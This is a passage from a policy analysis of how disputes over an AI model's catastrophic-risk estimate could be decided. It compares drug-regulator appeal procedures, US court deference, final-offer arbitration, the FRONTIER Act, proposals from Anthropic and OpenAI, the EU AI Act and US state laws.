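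For AI, fear of blame may lead a regulator to approve too many models, except just after an accident. If it approves a model with a true catastrophe risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, there is a 99.9% chance that the year passes without a catastrophe and nobody complains. But if it restricts a popular model, the developer and its customers notice the same day, as they did with Fable 5.

### Is the drug regulator too strict?

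US drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that a drug with no benefit will pass, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated which error rate would do the least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. An earlier version (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) explains the method in detail.

In the trials they consider, half the patients take the new drug and the other half take a placebo or an existing treatment. Write *α* for the chance that a useless drug passes and *β* for the chance that a useful one fails. For a trial of a given size, a stricter pass mark lowers *α* but raises *β*. If a new drug is equally likely to be useful or useless, the expected harm per patient after the trial is

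(*c*1 × *α* + *c*2 × *β*) / 2,

where *c*1 is the harm from taking a useless drug with side effects and *c*2 is the harm from going without a useful one. The trial itself also does harm, because some patients take a useless drug and everyone else waits longer for a useful one. Montazerhodjat and Lo chose the trial size and pass mark that minimised the total.

They took both harms from US statistics on the burden of disease, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They set *c*1 at 0.07 for every drug and *c*2 at the average severity of the disease.

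| Disease | Severity | Best false approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

By this measure, the usual 2.5% threshold is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. For pancreatic cancer, a standard trial with a 90% chance of detecting a useful drug would leave an expected harm of 0.036 per patient, compared with 0.014 for the best trial. Isakov and colleagues later put the best threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

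The 27.9% result for pancreatic cancer depends on the generous assumption that every useful drug is a cure, so that losing one counts as the whole burden of the disease. If the drug would relieve only a tenth of that burden, *c*2 falls to about 0.07. The closest match in Montazerhodjat and Lo's results is a form of pneumonia with that severity and similarly few patients, for which the best rate is 4.5%. Assuming that only one candidate drug in ten is useful, instead of one in two, would have about the same effect. With either change, there is still a case for a more lenient standard, but it is much weaker.

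A lower standard could also change which drugs companies submit. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator demands more evidence than they would need to convince themselves. If the standard were lower, a larger share of the drugs submitted might be useless, but the calculation assumes that this share stays the same.

There is also evidence that the FDA sometimes approves drugs too readily. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter and three colleagues, 2012) examines the drug review deadlines that Congress and the agency agreed on. Approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and the drugs approved then had more safety problems later, including market withdrawals and severe warnings. Those drugs may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that hurrying a regulator can cause false approvals.

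The FDA may therefore be too strict with some drugs and too lenient with others, and making it more or less cautious across the board would correct only one kind of error. According to the commentary *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first method the agency's guidance proposes is still a conventional one, calibrating the trial to the false-positive rate. An AI regulator would make a similar mistake if it used a threshold of 1 in 5,000 for every model. If restricting a model would forgo $4 billion in benefits instead of $2 billion, for example because hospitals relied on it, the threshold should be 1 in 2,500.

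### How drug companies appeal

Drug companies can challenge a refusal in both the United States and the European Union. The table compares the procedures, as described in *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017) from the FDA and *Procedural Advice on the Re-examination of CHMP Opinions* (2009) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The CHMP is the EMA's committee on human medicines. The EMA has since retired its guidance, but the main rules come from an EU regulation that the guidance quotes.

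| | FDA | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The next manager up | The same committee, with a different lead assessor |
| New evidence | None, including new analyses of old data | None that became available after the first opinion |
| Time | 30 days at each level, or longer if the manager needs a meeting or advice | Up to 60 days for the company to give its reasons, then up to 60 for the committee |
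| Outside experts | If the FDA agrees | If the company asks |

At the FDA, a company that disputes a decision must first ask the original reviewers to reconsider. It can then appeal to each higher level of management in turn, and eventually to the Commissioner, who may decline to hear the case. *Formal Dispute Resolution and the Food and Drug Administration* (Golden, 2020) describes two more elaborate alternatives that the agency still has but rarely uses. One is a formal hearing, which sometimes lasted for years. The other is a public board of scientists, which the FDA has convened only twice, for the sweetener aspartame and the contraceptive Depo-Provera.

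Most FDA appeals fail. Its drug centre granted 23 of 140 appeals (16%) from 2003 to 2014, according to the agency's own count, cited in Torrente and Kaur's *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2018). The rate was lower towards the end of that period. RAPS's *Industry conflicts with FDA* reports that the centre granted five appeals and denied 55 in fiscal years 2011 to 2014.

Torrente and Kaur, who represent companies in these appeals, argue that a company can get what it wants even when the FDA denies its appeal. In one of their cases, the reviewers had demanded at least one more clinical trial of a drug for a life-threatening condition. The FDA denied the appeal but sent the existing data to an advisory committee. The committee voted in favour, and the FDA approved the drug without the extra trial. Torrente and Kaur count seven wins among the nine products they helped take through the process from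 2015 to 2018, although the FDA would have recorded three appeals granted and nine denied. They also say they advise against appeals with poor prospects, so other companies should expect a lower success rate.

No comparable rate seems to exist for Europe. Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers (2026), in *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, studied 16 medicines that the committee rejected between 2021 and 2025. Twelve of the companies asked for a re-examination, after which seven received a second refusal and five withdrew. But the study included only medicines that failed in the end, so it could not have found a successful appeal. Pink Sheet's *Zero Success For Companies Appealing Negative CHMP Opinions In EU Last Year* describes a year in which all five completed appeals failed. Some appeals do succeed, such as the one for Rezurock, a treatment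 for a complication of transplants. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* records that it received a negative opinion in 2025 and a positive one after re-examination in January 2026.

These rates don't show how often the agencies are wrong, because an agency would reject most appeals whether it made few mistakes or refused to admit them. Comparing two agencies' decisions on the same drug reveals more. The FDA approved a sickle cell drug because patients in a trial had fewer hospital visits for sickle cell crises. Almost two years later, the EMA's committee recommended refusing it because the main study had not shown that it worked (Brennan, 2019, *EMA’s CHMP Offers Negative Opinion for Sickle Cell Drug*). In 2016, the FDA approved Exondys, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, over the objections of some of its own reviewers. The EMA's committee recommended refusing that drug too, and reaffirmed its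 opinion on re-examination (Mezher, 2018, *CHMP Backs 13 New Medicines, Maintains Negative Opinion of Sarepta’s Exondys*).

The two agencies may have required different amounts of proof. Still, an AI appeal body that asked another country's evaluators for their estimate could find a disagreement that an internal review would miss.

### Who should hear the appeal, and on what evidence?

An appeal body that closely resembles the original reviewers is likely to repeat their mistakes. If a model's true risk is one standard deviation below the threshold, a regulator relying on a single estimate will wrongly restrict it 16% of the time. When it does, a second assessor with independent errors has a 16% chance of making the same mistake. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, as it might be for a colleague who uses the same data and methods, the chance is about 62%.

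This is a reason to have outsiders hear the appeal rather than the next manager up. But a general court or tribunal may not understand the evidence, and a developer's competitors have a stake in the result. The best compromise would probably be a small standing panel of technical experts with clearance to see secret intelligence and no financial ties to developers.

Both drug agencies exclude new evidence from appeals, which stops companies from saving their best evidence for a second set of judges. The FDA treats new analyses as new evidence because the original official might have decided differently after seeing them. A company with new evidence has to take it back to the original reviewers.

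An AI regulator should do the same, but it would have to respond much faster. In June 2026 Anthropic produced its comparison with eight other models within 18 days of the government's order. Under the drug agencies' rules, Anthropic would have sent that comparison to the Commerce Department instead of an appeal body. This would be fair only if the department had to reply within a fixed time, say two weeks. Otherwise the developer could spend months waiting for a reply while the appeal body refused to consider the new evidence.

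The deadline for the appeal also matters, because the model in the worked case has a commercial life of one year. If the model is as safe as its developer believes, a 30-day appeal would cost society about $156 million, and one that took the full 120 days of the European timetable would cost about $625 million. An appeal body can move quickly if it limits the grounds for appeal in advance, as the NRC does for nuclear plants. The findings on drug deadlines are a reason not to allow the model automatically when time runs out.

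### Should the model be released during the appeal?

A developer will often ask the appeal body to suspend the restriction until it rules. But filing an appeal provides no new evidence about the model, so at equal odds the costs are the same as during a three-month test, $1.26 billion for full release and $500 million for keeping the restriction. Suspending the restriction would mean accepting the risk that the regulator had just refused, and a later ruling for the regulator could not undo a catastrophe in the meantime.

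Courts that consider such requests usually ask, among other things, whether the appellant is likely to win. That test is too generous to the developer here if "likely" means more likely than not. If the appeal body thinks after a first look that the developer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected loss from three months of release is still about $1 billion, twice the cost of keeping the restriction. The appeal body should suspend the restriction only if it thinks the regulator has less than a 19% chance of being right, the same limit that applied to the original decision.

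An obvious mistake, such as misreading a yearly figure as a monthly one, could meet that test, and the panel could then release the model within days. In less clear cases, the panel could allow access for some users, as Lutnick did for Mythos 5. It should never suspend a restriction on publishing a model's files, because publication cannot be undone.

### What the courts will review

In the United States, a company that loses its case within an agency can usually go to court, but judges rarely choose between two scientific estimates. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), environmental groups wanted army engineers to reassess a dam after a memo by state biologists and a federal soil survey suggested that it would damage fishing more than expected. The engineers relied on experts who disagreed, and the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the engineers. It held that when specialists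 disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a judge would find the other side more persuasive. The judge must still check that the agency considered the evidence and made a reasoned decision.

Under this standard, a court would probably uphold the restriction in the worked case if competent experts had produced the regulator's figure of 1 in 1,000. It would probably also uphold an approval of the same model if the regulator's experts had estimated 1 in 100,000. A judge can detect that a regulator ignored a test result or never explained its reasoning, but not that a reasonable estimate is wrong. The Livermore experts were well qualified, so a court would very likely have accepted their inflated earthquake figures.

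In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Courts still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially, and Congress can still give an agency discretion over a question. If Congress passed a law against "unreasonable" AI risks, judges would decide how far the regulator's power extended, but the regulator would still have considerable freedom in estimating the risk of a particular model.

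In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court strengthened deference on technical matters by telling judges to give agencies substantial leeway in choosing which effects to study and in how much detail. It reversed a lower court that had rejected the environmental review of a Utah railway for not fully examining the oil drilling and refining the line would encourage. The case concerned a law that requires agencies to study environmental effects but not to reach any particular decision, so it doesn't directly govern AI licences. But it suggests that a court would be reluctant to send an AI approval back merely because the regulator could have run one more test.

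Even this limited review may be unavailable, because the main US export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review. A developer facing an order like the one of June 2026 would have to make a narrower argument, for example that officials had exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

Where courts can review a decision, an internal appeal helps by creating a record for the judge to examine. The order of the appeal and the lawsuit can matter. Golden notes that the FDA refuses to hear an appeal while the company is suing over the same issue, as it did with the drug company Amgen. An AI developer would want to use a fast expert panel before suing, because the panel could correct the risk estimate directly.

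### Making the arbiter pick one figure

An appeal panel could also use final-offer arbitration, a method from pay disputes in which each side submits a figure and the arbiter must choose one of the two. In ordinary arbitration, the arbiter may choose any figure, so each side has a reason to exaggerate if it expects the arbiter to split the difference. The final-offer rule is meant to draw the two figures together, because an extreme offer will probably lose. Major League Baseball has used this method for players' salaries since 1974.

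In theory, they move closer but don't meet. Brams and Merrill worked out the best offers in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (1983). Suppose the two sides know only that the arbiter's own view follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. Each side keeps making its offer more extreme until the lower chance of winning cancels out the gain from a better result. The gap between the two offers is then

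*σ* × √(2π) ≈ 2.5 × *σ*.

Suppose a model's risk figure determines how many safeguards the developer must add, with each tenfold increase in risk adding the same cost. Both sides expect the arbiter's own estimate to be around 1 in 10,000, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. Their best offers are then about 1 in 2,400 and 1 in 42,000, which are 18 times apart rather than the original 100. If the standard deviation is a full order of magnitude, the best offers are about 320 times apart, which is wider than the original gap. The rule narrows the gap only if both sides can predict the arbiter fairly well, and nobody could do that for a new AI panel.

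The evidence on whether final-offer arbitration helps people settle is also weak. Most baseball cases settle before a hearing, but many might do so under any rule. In laboratory bargaining experiments, Ashenfelter, Currie, Farber and Spiegel (1992) found at least as many disputes under final-offer arbitration as under ordinary arbitration. The US government adopted a similar system for some medical bills in 2022, and the parties brought more than 300,000 disputes in the first year, over ten times as many as officials had expected.

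The rule has a bigger problem when the figure only decides whether a model may go ahead. Each side then cares only whether the winning figure is below 1 in 5,000, so the developer's best offer is just below that threshold, perhaps 1 in 5,001, and the regulator's is just above it, perhaps 1 in 4,999. The offers converge on the threshold, whatever the true risk is. The arbiter picks the offer closer to its own estimate, so that estimate decides the case and the arbiter learns nothing from the offers. Final-offer arbitration would be more useful for settling an amount, such as how much insurance a developer must buy.

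### Who can appeal an approval?

A developer can appeal a restriction, but the people a model might harm usually cannot appeal its approval. The FDA generally refuses appeals from anyone except the company that applied, because it thinks outsiders are very unlikely to have the necessary information. The EMA also reserves re-examination for companies. Outsiders can sometimes sue, as they did in *Marsh* and *Seven County*, but they must show that the decision injures them in particular. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it did not prescribe the drug and could not show such an injury. It might be even harder to sue over a small risk of catastrophe that everyone shares.

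One-sided appeals can make decisions worse overall, even if the appeal body is more accurate than the regulator. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 dangerous models and 100 safe ones and gets 16 of each wrong, with errors weighted as in the worked case. An appeal body corrects 70% of the wrong decisions that reach it but also overturns 5% of the right ones. In the table, everyone who can appeal does so.

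| Who can appeal | Dangerous models allowed | Safe models restricted | Cost of errors per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | 16 | $158 billion |
| Developers only | 20 | 5 | $171 billion |
| Both sides | 9 | 9 | $89 billion |

When only developers can appeal, the appeal body lifts restrictions on about eleven safe models and four dangerous ones. The dangerous ones are 27% of the models it frees, above the 19% at which the regulator should restrict a model. Further levels of appeal increase the chance of wrongly freeing a dangerous model. If each of three levels has a 5% chance of making this mistake, the total chance is 14%.

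The regulator may also lower its risk estimates over time if an appeal body can embarrass it only for restricting models. Suppose it lowered them all by half a standard deviation (a little more than a factor of two in the earlier example). False approvals of a model one standard deviation above the threshold would rise from 16% to 31%, and false restrictions of a model one standard deviation below it would fall from 16% to 7%. However, developers may not use every chance to appeal. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies want to stay on good terms with a regulator that will judge their future products, and an AI developer that releases several models a year has the same reason to accept a decision it thinks is wrong.

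A legislature could reduce the imbalance by appointing a public advocate with the right to appeal approvals. The advocate would need access to the developer's confidential evidence, or the FDA's objection about uninformed outsiders would apply. The advocate would also need a short deadline for filing appeals, so that developers could rely on an approval once the deadline had passed. The advocate could concentrate on approvals where an independent evaluator or one of the regulator's own staff had estimated a risk above the threshold.

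## Which rules do current AI laws and bills adopt?

A law can settle a dispute over an AI model's risk without mentioning a probability, but it needs to establish whose judgement can trigger a restriction, who has to prove what, whether people can use the model during the dispute, and who hears an appeal. The European Union has binding rules for the most capable models, and some US states require developers to publish their own risk assessments. Congress has passed no comparable law, so the more detailed American proposals for settling these disputes come from a bill and from developers.

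### The FRONTIER Act's two tests

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House with four co-sponsors. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

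Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering "the probability and magnitude of the model's anticipated benefits and catastrophic risks". This is essentially the worked case's comparison of *p* × *L* with *B*. The bill doesn't specify whose probability to use, although the model in that case passes with the developer's estimate and fails with the regulator's.

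The test is also lenient about smaller catastrophes. A model that was certain to cause $1 billion in damage every year would pass if its benefits were worth $2 billion.

Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department would apply this test, and every "very large" developer would have to hire one. A developer counts as very large if, over three years, it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not get it softened first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the verifier would have another seven to give a signed opinion on whether that response was enough. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could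 order a further assessment to check the findings.

Verifiers would have reasons to be both too strict and too lenient. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The bill sets no similar penalty for false alarms, so a nervous verifier might report every doubt. But a verifier might also be lenient because the developer hires it, as factories in Gujarat hired their auditors. The bill leaves most rules on conflicts of interest to later regulations.

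If a verifier decides that a model fails the test in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", the verifier must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue an emergency order, but doesn't have to. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and against smaller developers that have no verifier.

The verifier compares a model's benefits with its risks, but an emergency order from the Secretary requires only an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". A model certain to cause $1 billion in damage could therefore pass the verifier's test because of its benefits and still receive an emergency order. In the worked case, the model fails the verifier's test at the regulator's figure, because the expected loss is five times the benefit. But the Secretary might be unable to issue an order, because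 a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe over a year may not count as "impending".

### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and could cover the whole model or only certain users, uses or missing safeguards.

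The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with a written finding that set out the evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

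At the hearing, the Secretary "shall bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". The developer would also receive all the information behind the order, which Anthropic did not get in June. However, the bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", and the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would decide the case, including whether the Secretary has met that burden.

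A developer could sue only after a final order, unless it claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. It would then have to sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn an order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". As with other agency decisions, a court applying this standard would probably accept any reasonable risk estimate. Suing would not suspend the order.

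If the model in the worked case is as safe as its developer believes, 45 days under a provisional order would cost society about $234 million, and a 90-day final order would bring the total to about $700 million. If the regulator is right, the first 45 days would save about $990 million. The developer would have little reason to ignore the order while it waited, because the fine could reach $10 million a day and the developer earns only about $550,000 a day from the model.

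The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not issue another order like June's for that reason, but they might still avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as military use by a foreign government. The public might not learn about provisional orders, because the Secretary would only have to publish final ones.

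### Objections to the bill, and its prospects

In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought an earlier, broader draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The later bill strengthened some provisions, but its early-warning provisions have gaps. Only verifiers must refer an imminent risk, and only the largest developers need a verifier. The bill also doesn't protect employees from being fired for reporting a danger. And it lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need less computing power over time.

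Other critics think Congress should leave safety to the companies. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, took this position in television interviews in September (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Under this approach, the developer's risk estimate would be used in every case.

The bill would also override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. The clause that does this bars "new substantive obligations", so states might argue that their existing laws survive. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause targets.

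This could leave a gap in oversight, because the bill does not delay the ban on state rules, while large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take the work. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's plan for a federal law, Khan (2026) warns of this sequence, in which the state rules disappear before the federal ones work. Congress could avoid the problem by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement started.

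The bill may not get that far. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July and lists no further action as of early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Democrats will then control both chambers, so Trahan would be in the majority if she reintroduced the bill.

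### Anthropic's options for lawmakers

Anthropic's June 2026 framework offers lawmakers a choice of enforcement powers. The aim, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is to let the government block or deter dangerous releases without giving it overly broad power.

One option lets an agency act when it finds any of four violations. Three are procedural: the developer didn't complete or publish the required reports, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or the evaluator had too little time or access. The fourth is that the developer's assessment "and/or" the independent evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

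A legislature would need to replace "and/or" with either "and" or "or". With "or", an adverse finding by either the developer or the evaluator would be enough, which is the higher-figure rule. If both were honest and their errors were independent, 2.5% of models one standard deviation above the threshold would get through. With "and", both would have to report the danger, and 29% would get through under the same assumptions. But developers would have a reason not to report it. If they never did, the evaluator alone would decide under "or", and every model would get through under "and".

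Another option, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would stop the regulator from acting on its own risk assessment alone. In the worked case, it could not act on its estimate of 1 in 1,000 unless the developer or an evaluator also found a significant risk. This would protect developers from officials who exaggerate a danger for political reasons. Secret intelligence about attackers could then affect the decision only if the government shared it with an evaluator.

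The two options are not easy to combine, because Anthropic hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluator's job. If the enforcing agency could also be the evaluator, its own assessment would count after all. A law that adopted both ideas would have to separate the officials who estimate the risk from those who enforce the rules.

Anthropic suggests that the agency might also have to ask a court to impose any penalty or restriction. In urgent cases, a provisional restriction could take effect first and end after a set period unless a court upheld it. As plaintiff, the agency would normally bear the burden of proof. But if the violation is that an evaluator found a significant risk, the agency might need to prove only that the evaluator made the finding, not that the finding was right. A developer would want the law to let the judge examine the finding itself.

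Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. The framework reduces the first concern by covering only developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in research spending. A smaller rival would still face the full cost of compliance once it passed either limit. This is a reason to keep that cost low, but it doesn't show that "significant risk" is the wrong trigger. The larger weakness is that the framework doesn't define "significant risk", so two evaluators who both estimated a risk of 1 in 5,000 could disagree about whether it was significant.

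### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes leaving the final decision on release with developers. According to Khan, once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but could not approve or block a model. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

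In the worked case, the developer could release the model after reading the regulator's estimate of 1 in 1,000. It would have to explain itself publicly, but it would not have to meet a burden of proof or appeal a refusal. Khan credits the design with avoiding a single government censor, and thinks publicity and liability would be enough for most risks. Khan considers this the weakest part of the plan for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo the harm.

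Liability is also limited because the developer weighs it using its own risk estimate. Suppose the developer would earn $200 million from releasing a model and would lose the whole company, worth $500 billion, in a catastrophe. It would release the model if it believed the risk was below 1 in 2,500. The expected loss would be $500 million under the regulator's estimate but only $5 million under the developer's own, so the developer would release the model. Liability would therefore fail to restrain a developer that sincerely thought the government was wrong, although it would restrain one that secretly agreed with the government.

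Khan's other main objection is that a missed deadline would trigger automatic release, so the rule would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. An earlier House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year, and Khan doubts that this would be enough to hire scarce experts and set up secure computers. A developer could also make a missed deadline more likely by submitting several models at once. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic release. That would help, but if CAISI still couldn't block the model, the extension would only ensure that the public saw its findings before the release.

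OpenAI has since asked for more regulation. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by the company's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety rules and shared standards on when AI development should slow or stop. It still presents the blueprint as the route to a federal law.

### Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more demanding outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Parekh thinks its most novel idea is a legal "speed limit" on AI that helps build its own successor. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Anthropic already has its own 14-day wait.

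A fixed wait has an advantage over the other proposals because nobody has to agree on a probability first. It would give evaluators time to test a model before it influenced the next one, but it would delay safe models as long as dangerous ones. If the regulator and developer still disagreed afterward, the power to block training would matter more than the wait, and a law would have to specify whether officials could use that power based on their own estimate.

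Few people outside the company have welcomed the plan. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception", and Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) had already asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

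These are good reasons for Congress to write the details without relying on Anthropic, but weaker reasons to reject the plan, because a government that can block a developer's training is not letting the industry regulate itself. The industry would be more likely to capture the law through its definitions, for example if a model counted as "much stronger" only when it did better on tests that the leading developers designed.

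### The European Union

The EU AI Act already lets a regulator restrict a model based on the regulator's own risk assessment. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU AI Act puts the initial burden of proof on the developer, which it calls the provider. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception,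 but it must give "sufficiently substantiated arguments". If the Commission rejects these, the model stays in the class.

A developer that loses this argument faces extra work rather than a ban, so a demanding standard of proof is easier to defend, as with Claude Opus 4's extra safeguards. The Commission can also place a model in the class on its own initiative, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. After six months, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but it must give new reasons.

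The Commission has to do more before it can restrict a model. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information. If these aren't enough to assess whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code.

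Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a model's risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask the developer to limit the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion.

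The phrase "serious and substantiated concern" sets no probability threshold, so an official could reasonably apply it to a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year or 1 in 10,000. It does prevent the Commission from ordering safeguards on mere suspicion. If the developer offers during talks to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Such a deal could settle a dispute without either side accepting the other's estimate, provided the promised safeguards would be enough if the higher estimate were correct.

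The model can stay on sale throughout the Commission's investigation, because the Act requires no approval before release, and the investigation has no overall deadline. This is a serious weakness when a model is sold for only a year. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would suit an urgent danger better.

A developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision stays in effect during the case unless the judges suspend it. EU judges usually overturn a complex technical assessment only for a clear error, but they can use their own judgment to cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They may therefore examine the size of the fine more closely than the risk estimate behind it.

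The Code of Practice explains how developers can meet their duties. It is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, decide whether their models meet them, and must not go ahead with a model that doesn't. They must normally also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and found nobody qualified.

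The Code therefore relies on the developer's judgement at the time of release, and the Act lets the Commission overrule it later. If an evaluator disagrees with the developer, the developer does not have to lower its criteria or raise its estimate, but it would have to explain the disagreement to the Commission, which could then begin its own evaluation.

### US states and the White House Accord

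State laws mostly make the developer's own assessment public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation, but it can't block a model because state officials think the risk is higher than the developer does. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts some that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that honestly underestimated the risk would probably not break it.

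New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are laws of the same kind, and OpenAI's blueprint presents the requirements common to all three laws as a model for Congress. These laws could give a regulator the developer's risk estimate in a future dispute, but they don't specify what the regulator should do with its own. California's legislature has since passed two bills that would help provide a third estimate. Lehane describes SB 813 as a process for recognising qualified organisations that assess AI risks, and AB 1405 as registration and independence rules for AI auditors.

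The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check. An auditor's warning could embarrass a company, but the accord gives the government no new power to act on that warning.

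### What happens to two conflicting numbers?

The table compares the main texts. For Anthropic's framework, it assumes that lawmakers choose "or", cabined discretion and enforcement through the courts.

| Text | Whose assessment can restrict a model? | Who bears the burden? | What happens meanwhile? | Who hears an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The Commerce Secretary's | The Secretary, at the hearing | The model stays available until an order takes effect | The Secretary or a chosen officer, then a federal court |
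| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | The developer's or an evaluator's, but not the agency's | The agency, in court | The model stays available unless there is a provisional restriction | The courts |
| OpenAI's blueprint (proposal) | Only the developer's | Nobody | The developer waits for CAISI's evaluation or the deadline | Nobody, as there is no refusal |
| EU AI Act (law) | The Commission's | The developer on classification, the Commission on restrictions | The model stays available until the Commission acts | The EU courts |
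| California's SB 53 (law) | Only the developer's | The state, if it seeks a fine | The model stays available | The state courts, over a fine |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Only the developer's | Nobody | The developer decides | Nobody |

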